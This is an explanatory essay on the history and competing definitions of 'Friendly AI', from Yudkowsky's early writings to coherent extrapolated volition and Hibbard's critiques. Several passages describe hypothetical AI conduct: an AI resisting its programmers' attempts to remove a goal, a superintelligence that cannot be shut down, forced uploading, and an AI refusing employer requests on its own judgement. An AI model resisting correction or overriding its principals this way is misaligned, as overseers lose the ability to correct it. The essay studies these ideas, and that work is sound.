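# Is friendliness a property of an AI system or of its use? The definitions of "friendly AI" and what they imply

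## Where the term came from and what the question asks

"Friendly AI" is a term for advanced artificial intelligence that benefits people and does not harm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, introduced it around 2000. Until about 2015 it was a common name for the problem of making a very capable AI safe, at least among the few people then working on it. They never agreed on whether the term describes the design of a mind, the way an AI behaves, or its effects on the world. Another view is that the word "friendly" hardly applies to a machine at all, because the good and the harm come from the people who use it.

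There is little doubt that Yudkowsky coined the term. In *Friendly AI*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, he describes it as an old term he invented. Eugene Leitl (2002), a critic, also credited him with it, complaining in *Re: Post Singularity Earth* that "Friendly AI" was jargon nobody else used.

Most of the early arguments took place on two email lists. Extropians, the older list, was for transhumanists, who hope that technology will let people outgrow limits such as ageing and death. SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four") covered superintelligent AI and the risk of human extinction. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On 27 July of that year, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its stated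 purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The founders had in mind a seed AI, which is built to improve its own design, possibly to far beyond human ability. List members therefore argued about machines that might take over most of the universe, so the examples below may surprise a reader who expects chatbots.

The term also reflects a change in Yudkowsky's view of whether a programmer can shape an AI's motivations. In March 2000, in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, he called the motivations of an advanced AI a coinflip. Such minds might be nice or might wipe people out, and a programmer could not coerce one even by writing its source code. On that view, designers could not make an AI friendly and had no need of a term for doing so. By 14 September, in *Re: Goals*, he had come to think that a programmer could supply default goals in case life turned out to have no objective meaning.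 In the same message he resolved to write a web page specifically about "Friendly AI". In November, in *Re: AI safeguards*, he admitted to having been "somewhat cavalier", mostly because he had taken it for granted that morality was objective. Presumably he had thought that a clever enough mind would discover the objective morality for itself and act on it.

When Yudkowsky announced a first version of the web page to the Extropians the following April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), it was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper it was meant to be added to. In June the Institute published it, at near book length, as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. By then he had also given a talk on the subject at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was in the audience, and Yudkowsky reported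 in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (2000) that he saw no sign Minsky had learned anything from the talk.

### The capital letter

On 5 September 2000, in the thread *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky wrote "friendly AI" in lower case and meant something close to the ordinary word. He argued that nobody could build a friendly AI without being the AI's friend. Nine days later, in the message about the web page, he capitalized the F, and he came to insist on the difference between "Friendly" and "friendly".

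An exchange on the Extropians list in April 2002 shows why the definition of Friendliness mattered. A member had asked about an AI so advanced that it moves every conscious being into a computer simulation ("uploading") without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: singularity logic loop*, answered that any true superintelligence could do this, but that doing it to unwilling people would violate Friendliness. Lee Corbin (2002), in *Definitions of friendliness?*, did not see why. He argued that everyone would be better off uploaded, whether they realised it or not. At the very least, their lives would seem the same as before but would be in no danger of ending, and would probably include fewer small annoyances such as red lights.

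Yudkowsky replied the same morning in *Re: Definitions of friendliness?*: "It'd be friendly but not Friendly." An AI that uploads people without their consent instead of exterminating them is friendly in the everyday sense, because it is considerate and may even leave them better off, but it doesn't meet the technical standard. He said the same of an AI that takes 99% of the universe for itself and leaves 1% to the humans, who live inside it and get its help whenever they ask.

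The first case plainly lacks consent. The second is harder to interpret, since these humans get whatever help they ask for, and Yudkowsky did not explain it. A message he sent to SL4 two months later, *Re: QUES: CFAI* (2002), may give a clue. In it he wrote that the transition to superhuman intelligence belongs to humanity, and that programmers who imposed their own morals on it would be stealing it. An AI that keeps nearly everything for itself seems to be stealing in the same way, however generous it is with the rest.

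On the list, Robert Bradbury sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that forced uploading violates the Extropian principle of self-direction. Samantha Atkins (2002) doubted that consent could matter so much. In *Re: Definitions of friendliness?*, she gave the example of a madman who will destroy himself and others, and who is too mad to agree to treatment. A compassionate superintelligence might see many humans the same way. Atkins has a point, since doctors do sometimes treat people who refuse. But her example is persuasive because lives are in danger, and Corbin's commuters were in no such danger. At most, it shows that a rule requiring consent needs exceptions, which someone would have to specify.

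The capital F marks "Friendly" as a technical term whose meaning differs from the ordinary one. In June 2002 a newcomer to the list objected that non-violence and friendliness are different things. Yudkowsky replied, in *Re: defining definitions*, that the capitalized word usually referred to the theory in *Creating Friendly AI*. In the wiki entry on the subject carried by GreaterWrong, a site for reading LessWrong, the editors keep the capital and explain that a Friendly AI need not be personable, compassionate, fun to spend time with or even conscious. On the entry's discussion page in 2009, they argued over whether to write "unFriendly" or "unfriendly". One editor thought there could be no strong reason either way. Another argued that the lowercase letter invites readers to assume that any AI that seems nice meets the strict standard, a mistake that could lead to human extinction.

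### "Eliezer-Friendly"

Yudkowsky had argued that an AI which gets better at manipulating reality can be more efficiently Friendly. Leitl (2000) replied in October of that year, in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, that it can also be more efficiently the opposite. He asked Yudkowsky to stop using the word "friendly" because it means different things to different people. His examples ranged from Nazis, who thought they were ridding the world of an evil, to parents who forbid a child something. He called the word "not observer-invariant", borrowing from physics the idea of a quantity that is the same whoever measures it. He wrote that if Yudkowsky wanted to use an AI to impose his own idea of the good on everyone else, he should be open about it and call the AI "Eliezer-Friendly".

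This is a serious objection, and capitalizing "Friendly" does not answer it. Yudkowsky had two replies. The first came in the uploading thread, where Leitl cited the quarrel with Corbin as further proof that no consensus existed. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed a consensus on Friendliness content, meaning the particular values an AI holds. He said his task was to get the structure right, meaning the design by which the AI acquires, checks and corrects its values. The AI would then have to get the content right.

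Yudkowsky's second reply, in the June message to SL4, does more to answer Leitl. He wrote that *Creating Friendly AI* tries to explain how to make sure it doesn't matter who the programmers are. The AI would begin with its programmers' moral judgements as a rough guide. It would then trace those judgements back to their causes and separate what is peculiar to those few people from what all humans share, so that a different team following the same method would produce the same AI. If there was no single best answer, he leaned towards an AI with a "typical" morality, picked from a range of equally good ones without regard to where its makers stood.

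This seems to answer the "Eliezer-Friendly" complaint only in part. The method would stop the programmers from copying their own opinions into the machine. But it rests on the judgement that shared human feeling is the right place to look for morality, which some observers reject, for instance those who think that scripture settles what is good. Leitl's complaint would then apply to the method instead of the values.

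### Two questions under one word

The people in these disputes often answered different questions: which thing is friendly, and how good it has to be.

Even the term's promoters differed on the first point. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for newcomers, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky described Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence", which is a kind of design. Michael Roy Ames, another contributor to the Extropians list, insisted in a message of June 2002 that it was one specific design. The wiki's editors defined it by outcomes.

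Judging friendliness by an AI's goals and judging it by its conduct can give different answers, as Yudkowsky himself had noticed. In *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000), which Dan Fabulich quoted and answered the same day in *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000), he remarked that whether an AI's highest goal is Friendliness or hostility does not obviously affect the best way to play chess. If one AI of each kind played chess, they would differ completely under a definition based on goals, though no number of games would show it, and would be equally friendly under a definition based on conduct for as long as they only played chess.

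An everyday case illustrates both questions. A woman asks an AI system to write to her bank about a payment she never made. It writes a clear, courteous letter, and she gets her money back. A man then asks the same system for a clear, courteous letter from a bank, asking a customer to confirm her account details. He sends it to a thousand pensioners and empties the accounts of those who reply.

"Friendly" could describe the model, the system, the deployment or the results. The model is the trained network that composes the text. It was the same on both days, so if friendliness belongs to the model, the verdict must be the same for both. The system is the product built around the model. It was also the same on both days, but its maker could change it overnight without changing the model, by adding a filter that blocks letters written in a bank's name. The deployment is the setting in which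 the system runs, including its users and rules. If a bank had offered this system only to its own staff, the man could not have used it. The results were opposite, so anyone who applies the word to results has to call the same system friendly on the first day and unfriendly on the second.

That leaves open how strict the standard should be. Judged on its own, the model fails a standard of doing no harm, because it helped to rob people. It may well pass a standard of benefit on the whole, if it wrote enough honest letters. Under a standard of humane values, the result depends on whether the good of people is among the things the model pursues, and perhaps on whether it would have refused had it known what the man was doing. The most demanding standard is proof, which the model fails even if the man never uses it, because somebody must be able to show in advance that the AI will do good.

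Separating these questions makes the old disputes easier to follow. Corbin and Yudkowsky pictured the same AI doing the same thing to the same people, and disagreed only about the standard. Leitl also questioned the standard, asking whose it was. Yudkowsky first replied that he needed only to get the structure right, which didn't satisfy Leitl because it was about the thing that has to meet the standard.

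The word has since gone out of fashion. According to a note at the top of the wiki entry on GreaterWrong, it was replaced from around 2015 by "AI alignment", a term that is also much debated. Yudkowsky now explains a friendly AI as an advanced AI successfully aligned with an idealised version of humane values. Both questions remain under the new name. An "aligned" AI must be aligned with something, and in one common sense, called intent alignment, it only has to try to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good, so the system that wrote the swindler's letter would count as aligned.

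The term has never applied to every machine. Yudkowsky gives the example of a rock, which is neither Friendly nor UnFriendly. According to the wiki, some AIs, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, might also do good or harm depending only on how their operators use them. If most AI is like that, it is a mistake to look for friendliness in the machine itself.

People have given three answers to the question of whether safety is a property of an AI system or of its use. The first is that it is a property of the system, because the AI's goals and design determine whether it does good or harm, whoever uses it. The second is that it is a property of the use, because the same AI works equally well for an honest customer and a swindler, and only what people do with it is good or bad. The third is that it depends on both, because some models are safer to give people than others, but nobody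 can tell how safe a particular deployment is without also looking at its users, rules and safeguards.

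## Friendliness as a property of the mind: Yudkowsky's definitions

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) made the fullest early case that safety belongs to the AI itself. He defined "Friendly AI" in three places, and the definitions don't match. The first two concern what an AI does, while the third, in a section headed "The Actual Definition of Friendliness", concerns the values an AI would settle on once it had finished correcting them.

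### Two definitions by conduct

Yudkowsky first defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AIs advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The last condition excludes a lot of software, such as a program that sorts mail, which may be useful or harmful but doesn't plan in this way. The definition covers every AI that can make such plans, including those far more intelligent than people, so Yudkowsky rules out any safety measure that depends on the AI staying stupid or believing something false. Such a measure might work for a while, but it would fail as the AI improved.

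Yudkowsky adds that the term doesn't imply any particular internal solution, such as copying the human instincts for friendship. It refers to "a set of external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly.'" He expects twenty futurists to give twenty different accounts of which behaviours those are. He considers an AI that kills someone nearly always unFriendly, but allows for exceptions, citing a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a dying patient who has asked for it. His rough summary of friendliness is "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He intends this for human readers, who would know how to interpret it, and not as an instruction to a machine.

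Neither definition mentions motives, but the book can still be read as a defence of the view that safety lies in the mind. In the chapter on goals, Yudkowsky agrees that people ultimately care about results. He would accept an AI that always chose the first option in alphabetical order, provided that it behaved well and went on behaving well after rewriting its own code, but he doesn't believe that such an AI could exist. He argues that, as far as anyone knows, a mind can act coherently only by modelling the world and predicting what its actions will do, so good results have to come from what goes on inside it.

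The book's glossary gives the term three senses. "Friendly AI" can mean the field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, or an AI that is currently Friendly. An AI could fit only one of the last two senses if it was designed to be Friendly but isn't, or if it is Friendly by chance.

### Why the mind has to do the work

Most machines are safe partly because of external safeguards. A car's safety depends on its brakes, but also on driving tests, speed limits and police. Yudkowsky thought designers should expect an advanced AI to have no such external safeguards.

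Yudkowsky reached this view by applying an engineer's kind of caution. A cautious forecast of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer designs the bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The designer of a Friendly AI should likewise plan for the AI that would be hardest to survive. That AI gets from its first self-improvements to superintelligence in weeks or hours. It has its own nanotechnology (machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules), so it doesn't need anyone's cooperation, and nobody can shut it down. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was also the most likely outcome. If he was right, users, laws and off switches can't protect people, so any protection has to be in the AI itself.

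He also argued that built-in restraints would fail if the AI's own goals gave it no reason to keep them: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." If the programmers add a rule that the AI regards as an error, they need a second rule to stop it from removing the first, and further rules to block each new line of thought that might lead around them. Before long they have reason to fear every improvement in the AI's reasoning, a situation he called the "Adversarial Swamp".

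Yudkowsky's alternative was to make Friendliness the AI's only ultimate goal, or "supergoal". The AI would pursue other goals, including more intelligence, only insofar as it predicted that they would serve Friendliness. It could delete the supergoal but would have no reason to. He compares it to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but didn't because he cared about the people who would have suffered.

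A serious remaining problem is that the programmers may get the goal wrong. If an AI has three supergoals that it considers correct by definition, it will resist its programmers' attempt to remove one, because it will predict that its future self would pursue only the other two, which is worse by its present standards. Even a slight mistake in a goal would then be permanent. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, and treat what the programmers tell it as evidence about whether those guesses are right. He called this "external reference semantics".

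He illustrates this with numbers. The AI is 90% confident that some action X is Friendly, so out of 100,000 ways the world might be, X is Friendly in 90,000. In 72,000 of those the programmer says so, in 9 she mistakenly calls it unFriendly, and in the other 17,991 she doesn't comment. If X is in fact unFriendly, she will very probably say so. Suppose she does in 9,000 of the remaining 10,000 cases. Then she calls X unFriendly in 9,009 cases altogether, and X is Friendly in only 9 of them, so hearing her say it should lower the AI's confidence in X from 90% to about 0.1%. The AI changes its mind because it wants to get Friendliness right and believes that she knows something about it, so nobody has to force the correction on it.

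In the book, structure is mainly the part of the design that makes the AI want to learn. Yudkowsky thought only this part was specific to Friendly AI, because any AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness would already be good at learning.

The same design is supposed to deal with bad users. In a simple AI sold for data mining, fulfilling requests is a subgoal, and the AI might be 98% confident that fulfilling a request is Friendly. The other 2% leaves it room to discover exceptions. In Yudkowsky's example, it might learn to refuse requests from Saddam Hussein, who then ruled Iraq. A mature Friendly AI will also refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from anybody else. If this works, the AI will refuse the swindler who wants a letter in a bank's name, without needing a filter or a rule about who may use the system.

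The argument depends heavily on its assumption about the AI's power. If AI improves slowly, and people can switch it off or restrict who uses it, those measures provide some of the protection. The argument would then still show that a good mind is well worth having, but not that it is the only thing that matters.

### Programmer-independent normative altruism

If an AI's goals are guesses about Friendliness, those guesses must be about something, which the third definition specifies.

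Yudkowsky divides a person into three layers. The bottom layer, which he calls "panhuman", is the complex mental machinery that people share, with each piece found in at least 99% of them. The middle, "Gaussian" layer covers whatever people have in differing amounts, such as an ability or the strength of an emotion, and these amounts nearly always follow a bell curve. The top layer is personality, which includes a person's beliefs and the ideas they have picked up. A programmer's politics belong to the top layer, so the AI should base its final values only on the lower two.

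The AI then combines everyone's preferences. Any one person's preference is like a cloud spread over possible events, dense where an event satisfies the preference well and thin where it barely does. If the preference comes from the shared machinery, overlaying the clouds of all humans should produce a slightly larger cloud with a clear centre, and whatever lies squarely in that centre belongs to humanity rather than to any one person. Where people differ only in how much of a trait they have, the AI turns up the abilities it recognises as good, and for other traits it can take the right level from the combined picture of humanity.

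Selfishness mostly disappears in this process. Ann and Bob each want the most for themselves, so their clouds have different centres and the total is thin everywhere. Altruism adds up, because people who want everyone to do well want the same thing. Yudkowsky compares the difference to that between ordinary light and a laser.

People also disagree about what is fair, which Yudkowsky addressed with an example of two children and a candy bar. The boy says he should get all of it, and the girl says they should each get half. A compromise between these claims would give the boy three quarters, but Yudkowsky argued that half is fair whatever the boy demands. Likewise, if 95% of people think an even split of the Solar System is fair, and each of the other 5% thinks that he personally should get all of it, the 5% have no effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky doubted that anything important would depend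 on the personality layer, but if something did, a majority could settle that too.

He calls the result "programmer-independent normative altruism". An AI can start without it, as long as its design will converge on it. Until then, the AI follows a provisional rule, "volition-based Friendliness", under which it avoids causing involuntary pain, death or alteration and tries to fulfil people's requests.

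Ideally the convergence would be complete, which is why Yudkowsky writes of "the" Friendly AI rather than "a" Friendly AI. In case it is incomplete, he sets three tests for whether it is good enough.

"Definitional feasibility" requires the possible results to agree with one another at least as well as human intuitions do. Yudkowsky guessed that at least 95% of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, so an AI has to get at least that right. "Navigational feasibility" requires the AI to do at least as well as any living human would, or any human whose mind had been copied into a computer and improved to superintelligence. If it isn't obviously that good, the extra risk of going ahead with it must at least be small compared with the risk that war or some other technology destroys everyone first. "Normative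 political feasibility" requires that what any individual could gain or lose from the remaining differences be tiny compared with what everyone gains, presumably so that nobody has much reason to fight over who builds the AI.

Under the navigational test, whether an AI is Friendly enough to launch depends partly on how dangerous the rest of the world is, so the same AI could pass when nuclear war looked likely and fail in calmer times.

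Another difficulty is that combining the clouds cancels selfish preferences, which point in different directions, but strengthens biases that almost everyone shares. Most people, for example, care more about humans than about pigs, and this preference may be a prejudice or may be correct. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI would also test what it finds against standards that people share, such as consistency and a dislike of arbitrary distinctions. That may well help, but the result would then depend on how the AI weighs those standards against the preference, which the picture of the clouds doesn't specify.

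The third definition repairs a weakness in the second, which defines Friendly behaviour as what a human would call friendly but doesn't specify which human. The third specifies humanity as a whole. A particular AI could still be Friendly under one definition and not the other. Yudkowsky hoped for a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Such an AI would not kill people off, but it might well do things that the humans nearest to it would not call friendly.

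### The toaster oven

Yudkowsky uses a toaster oven to explain the difference between a mind and a tool. The oven doesn't know that its purpose is to make toast, and it will set fire to bread as readily as toast it. According to *What is Friendly AI?*, people can use a tool for whatever they like, whereas a mind can have a sense of its own purpose and act on it.

In footnote 93 of the book, Yudkowsky turns this into an argument about misuse. He imagines a mature Friendly AI that works for DoubleClick, an online advertising company, and refuses to target banner ads for cigarette companies. The AI tells its employers that they can buy a tool-level AI if they want that done. Yudkowsky then remarks that a tool nobody can misuse would have to be aware of itself and its purpose, and would then no longer be a tool.

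Spelled out, the reasoning seems to go like this:

1. A tool does whatever its user makes it do.
2. So nothing in a tool can prevent misuse.
3. To prevent misuse, a thing has to recognise when a use conflicts with its purpose.
4. It can do this only if it knows what it is and what it is for.
5. Anything that knows this is a mind.
6. So only a mind can be proof against misuse.

If the argument works, it also explains why people accustomed to tools think an AI's safety depends on how it is used, since that is true of tools.

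Step 2 is too strong as it stands. A thermostat that cuts the power makes it harder to start a fire with a toaster oven, even though the thermostat has no understanding of what the oven is for. Designers can prevent the misuses they have thought of, but they can't make a thermostat recognise a misuse that nobody thought of. Yudkowsky's argument may need only this weaker claim.

The footnote makes knowing one's purpose a necessary condition, but not a sufficient one, since an AI might know that its purpose is to sell cigarettes. The purpose also has to be good, which the Friendliness supergoal is meant to guarantee.

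The AI also has to know what is going on. The swindler's request was one that a bank employee might make on any working day. An AI that cares about pensioners, and knows that it does, still can't tell the swindler from an employee unless it can find out who is asking. A decent pharmacist might likewise fill a well-forged prescription. Yudkowsky's glossary allows for such cases by defining a "failure of Friendliness" as a mistake that leads an otherwise Friendly AI to do something unFriendly, perhaps because it is wrong about the world. By his own account, then, somebody can still misuse a Friendly AI. He might answer that a superintelligence would see through the swindler, and it probably would if it could look into the man's affairs, but not if it received only the text of his request.

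A refusal helps only if nobody else will do the job. In the DoubleClick example, the company can take the AI's advice, buy the tool, and target the cigarette ads anyway. This couldn't happen in Yudkowsky's "Sysop Scenario", where a superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Harming someone without their permission becomes as impossible as breaking a law of physics, so a wrongdoer can't get the job done elsewhere. The argument from the toaster oven is therefore strongest for a single AI with enormous power, and much weaker for one product among many.

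### Where use comes back in

Yudkowsky says that what a perfectly Friendly AI would do depends on its job. If people ask it to control a city's traffic, it does what is perfectly Friendly for a traffic controller, which is different from what it would do if they asked it to run a solar system. What it does also depends on the facts. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side causes fewer, so a Friendly controller directs cars to whichever side is safer.

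This needn't make friendliness a matter of use, just as a good doctor can give different patients different treatments without becoming a different doctor. But it does make conduct hard to judge by itself. Someone who saw the AI send all the cars to the left would need the accident figures to tell whether that was Friendly.

Yudkowsky's comparison with bridges is more awkward for his view that friendliness is a property of the mind. He says an AI that remains Friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably be Friendly in charge of traffic lights, but the reverse may not be true, just as a minivan can cross a bridge designed for tanks but a tank can't cross one designed for minivans. An AI may therefore be safe in one job and unsafe in another, so we can't say whether it is Friendly without knowing what powers it will have. Yudkowsky avoids this difficulty by always designing for the case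 where the AI has the most power.

But he asks less of businesses. A nonprofit such as the Singularity Institute, which meant to build a seed AI, should give the AI as much Friendliness as it can usefully hold. A company should match the effort to how intelligent its AI is, how far it can improve itself and how much computing power it has. Even a company that seriously expects its AI to surpass humans one day can make do with the 10% of Friendliness content that provides 90% of the functionality. He writes that a very wary conscience might be a nuisance in a tool-level AI, since no one wants a data-mining system arguing with the chief executive that layoffs might be unFriendly.

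With such a system, the chief executive decides about the layoffs, and whether the system does harm depends on him and on the laws he has to obey. According to *What is Friendly AI?*, every AI that existed in 2001 was a tool and made no independent decisions that could help or harm anyone. Together, these statements imply that the safety of every AI then in existence depended on how people used it, and the claim that safety belongs to the mind was about machines that nobody had yet built.

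### Coherent extrapolated volition

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) used "Friendliness" to mean the aim, and Friendly AI theory was now the means of reaching it. He compared explaining the aim to explaining toast, and explaining the theory to explaining a toaster oven. He also warned that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading name and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. In 2001 he had said that the target was Martin Luther King, but the new process would have no moral authority, and he wanted it to help people without arguing with them.

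The new definition starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

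To "extrapolate" a volition is to work out what someone would want under better conditions. In the paper, these include knowing more, as in Fred's case, and thinking faster. People would also be more like the people they wish they were. For example, suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred. Lastly, people would have "grown up farther together", because they develop their values in the company of others.

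The AI is to act where these extrapolated wishes agree, or "cohere". Yudkowsky named three things that should make the AI less ready to act. "Spread" is unpredictability in what someone would want, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen. Within two days, Yudkowsky decided that these voting rules belonged to a later stage, but he left them in to show that he was still working things out. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and do no harm.

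This is only an "initial dynamic", a procedure for getting started. Its first task is to find out what humanity would like to replace it with, which might not be a Friendly AI of any kind. In 2001 the method was to look for what all humans already share, but in 2004 it was to work out what they would come to share after learning and argument. The 2004 method also lets them reject the method itself.

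In one respect, this makes safety depend even more on the AI. Yudkowsky argues that unless someone solves the technical problem, the designers' intentions won't affect the outcome. When people used to ask him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he replied that it would cover the solar system in tiny copies of the Qur'an. Well-meaning researchers who trained an AI to make people smile would get tiny smiley faces instead, and everyone would die in either case. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks having decent people in charge is enough.

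In another respect, it makes safety depend less on the AI and more on what people are like. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of humanity cares about being nice. The other 80% might then vote for a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. He calls this a real possibility, but he refuses to have the programmers rule it out in advance, because that would amount to their taking over the world. The AI would then have carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, exactly as its makers designed it to, but hardly anybody would call its behaviour friendly in the 2001 sense.

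His main protection against this is a "Last Judge", a person the programmers could appoint to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. As he puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." After a no, the programmers could try another way of defining what humanity wants, but he would allow them only about three attempts, because trying many and keeping a favourite would mean choosing the outcome themselves. He wasn't sure that a Last Judge would be necessary. If one is, the AI's safety depends partly on someone's decision about whether to run it.

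### Hibbard's objections

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had criticised the Institute's earlier guidelines on Friendly AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he thought the new theory an improvement, mainly because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". Some of his objections to it are much stronger than others.

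Two of Hibbard's objections don't seem to succeed. One is that the theory assumes a "final" state of human history, when history has always been open-ended. But Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't expect humankind to use the procedure for ever, and its purpose is to make way for something better. The other objection is to a plan, described elsewhere by the Institute, to prove mathematically that an AI's main goal would never change. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some truths unproved. Drawing on an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose, Hibbard infers that an AI open to such a proof would probably be less capable than humans. But Penrose's argument is much disputed, and the theorem doesn't show that this particular truth is unprovable, since programmers do prove some things about programs.

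A better objection comes from Hibbard, who thinks the theory confuses intelligence with friendliness. He argues that any intelligent agent predicts the future in order to get what it values, so extrapolation is part of being intelligent. Without it, he says, the theory is close to his own proposal, in which an AI learns to bring about long-term human happiness. He is right that discovering the diamond is in box B takes only intelligence. But intelligence doesn't settle whether to give Fred the box he asked for or the one he would have asked for, or whether to count a hatred that he wishes he didn't have. Those are questions about values, and the 2004 definition consists largely of answers to them.

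Hibbard also finds it inconsistent that Yudkowsky derides AIs that would fill the universe with smiley faces, as if they couldn't tell a drawing from a happy person, yet expects his own AI to read emotions well enough to notice when humanity screams. This objection partly misses the point of the smiley faces, which is that training might give an AI a goal that tiny faces satisfy, even if it can easily tell them from people. Still, Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to give an AI the right goal, as he admits: "This says what I currently want. It doesn't say how to do it."

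The missing part matters because an AI would have to be extremely capable before it could work out what humanity would want. Hibbard asked what values would guide it until then. Human brains and evolution both depend heavily on reinforcement, which requires something to reward, and he doubted that an AI could become intelligent without it, or at least that it could do so without being hopelessly inefficient. His question is hard for anyone who locates safety in the AI's values, since the values it will have later don't protect anyone while it is still learning. The provisional rule of 2001 partly answered it. In the 2004 paper, a young AI that finds the extrapolation too chaotic stops or calls a programmer, but neither proposal specifies what drives the learning.

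He also doubted that the extrapolation would produce a single volition. A prediction covers many possible futures, and people might want different things in each. Yudkowsky had expected a spread, and he needed agreement on only a few urgent matters. He suggested that it might be enough for the AI to be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. That seems plausible for a proposition like "don't let us go extinct", but it is hard to say for anything more ambitious.

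Hibbard's most damaging objection is political. If humanity's wishes don't cohere and the AI shuts itself down, as it should, nothing prevents somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method. As Hibbard read the paper, Yudkowsky was advising people to ignore the politics of AI design, which left the Institute with no plan except to finish before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its members with prison if they carried on. He said this had happened to George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977, because the device threatened the government's ability to read foreign codes.

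Yudkowsky could reply that the plan was to finish first, and that a Friendly superintelligence, once running, could deal with any rivals. But this protects people only if the Friendly AI arrives before the others and its makers keep control of it until then, and the AI's good values do little to make either happen.

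## Rival early definitions: Hibbard, Goertzel and Legg

Hibbard had been making his political objection since 2003, and he also had a rival proposal. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build a general intelligence, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had different objections. Like Yudkowsky, all three wanted advanced AI to be good for people, but they disagreed with him about what would make it so and how sure anyone could be beforehand.

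### Hibbard: teach the machine to value happiness

Hibbard published his proposal in a computer graphics journal in 2001, and Yudkowsky quoted the central passage in an email five years later. Hibbard thought intelligent machines need emotions to guide their learning rather than laws to constrain their behaviour. The main emotion should be unconditional love for all humans. Designers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a much more capable machine as its innate values, so that human happiness rewards it and unhappiness punishes it. The machine would also learn to predict how happy people will be, as investors' programs learn to predict prices, and would value the happiness it predicts.

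This is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and comes to favour those that earned a reward. The resulting definition of a safe AI is much simpler than Yudkowsky's. An AI is safe if its goal is for people to be happy in the long run, and nobody has to work out which parts of the mind all humans share.

Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) made four objections to the Singularity Institute's (SIAI) approach. The first was that it ignored politics. The Institute had expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be the best at making an AI Friendly. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not researchers' five-thousand-dollar ones. The corporations and governments that owned these AIs would give them their own values, either profit or political and military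 power. The dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He wanted a broad public movement to demand regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as governments stop companies from selling dangerous cars and household chemicals.

His second objection was to undefined words such as "valid" and "good", which no longer appear in the 2004 theory. His third was that only a superintelligence could apply Yudkowsky's final definition of Friendliness, because applying it requires knowing most humans well enough to separate the layers of their minds. Until one existed, the programmers would choose the values that guide the AI's learning. Both objections relate to ownership, because a programmer's employer can make any decision that the guidelines leave to the programmer.

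Hibbard's fourth objection matters less for safety than the others. It was to the Institute's view of intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, or adjusting one's confidence in a belief as evidence comes in. Hibbard considered Bayesian reasoning important but insufficient. He argued that an intelligent system also has to solve the "credit assignment problem" of working out which of its many past actions earned a reward, and he thought reasoning evolved to solve it. Yudkowsky held that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, not the other way round.

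### Six assumptions

Yudkowsky replied within a day. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI any values also knows how to give it values that fairly represent the species. People who fight over an AI's values without that knowledge, he wrote, are "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because their AI won't do what they meant. He also found it hard to believe that anyone capable of learning how to give an AI values would use that skill for something as petty as profit or power.

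That last step is weak. The physicists who built the atomic bomb understood their subject very well, and they built it for a government at war. Yudkowsky gave an assurance that he was not for sale, but even if only a few people could make an AI Friendly, an employer might hire one of the others.

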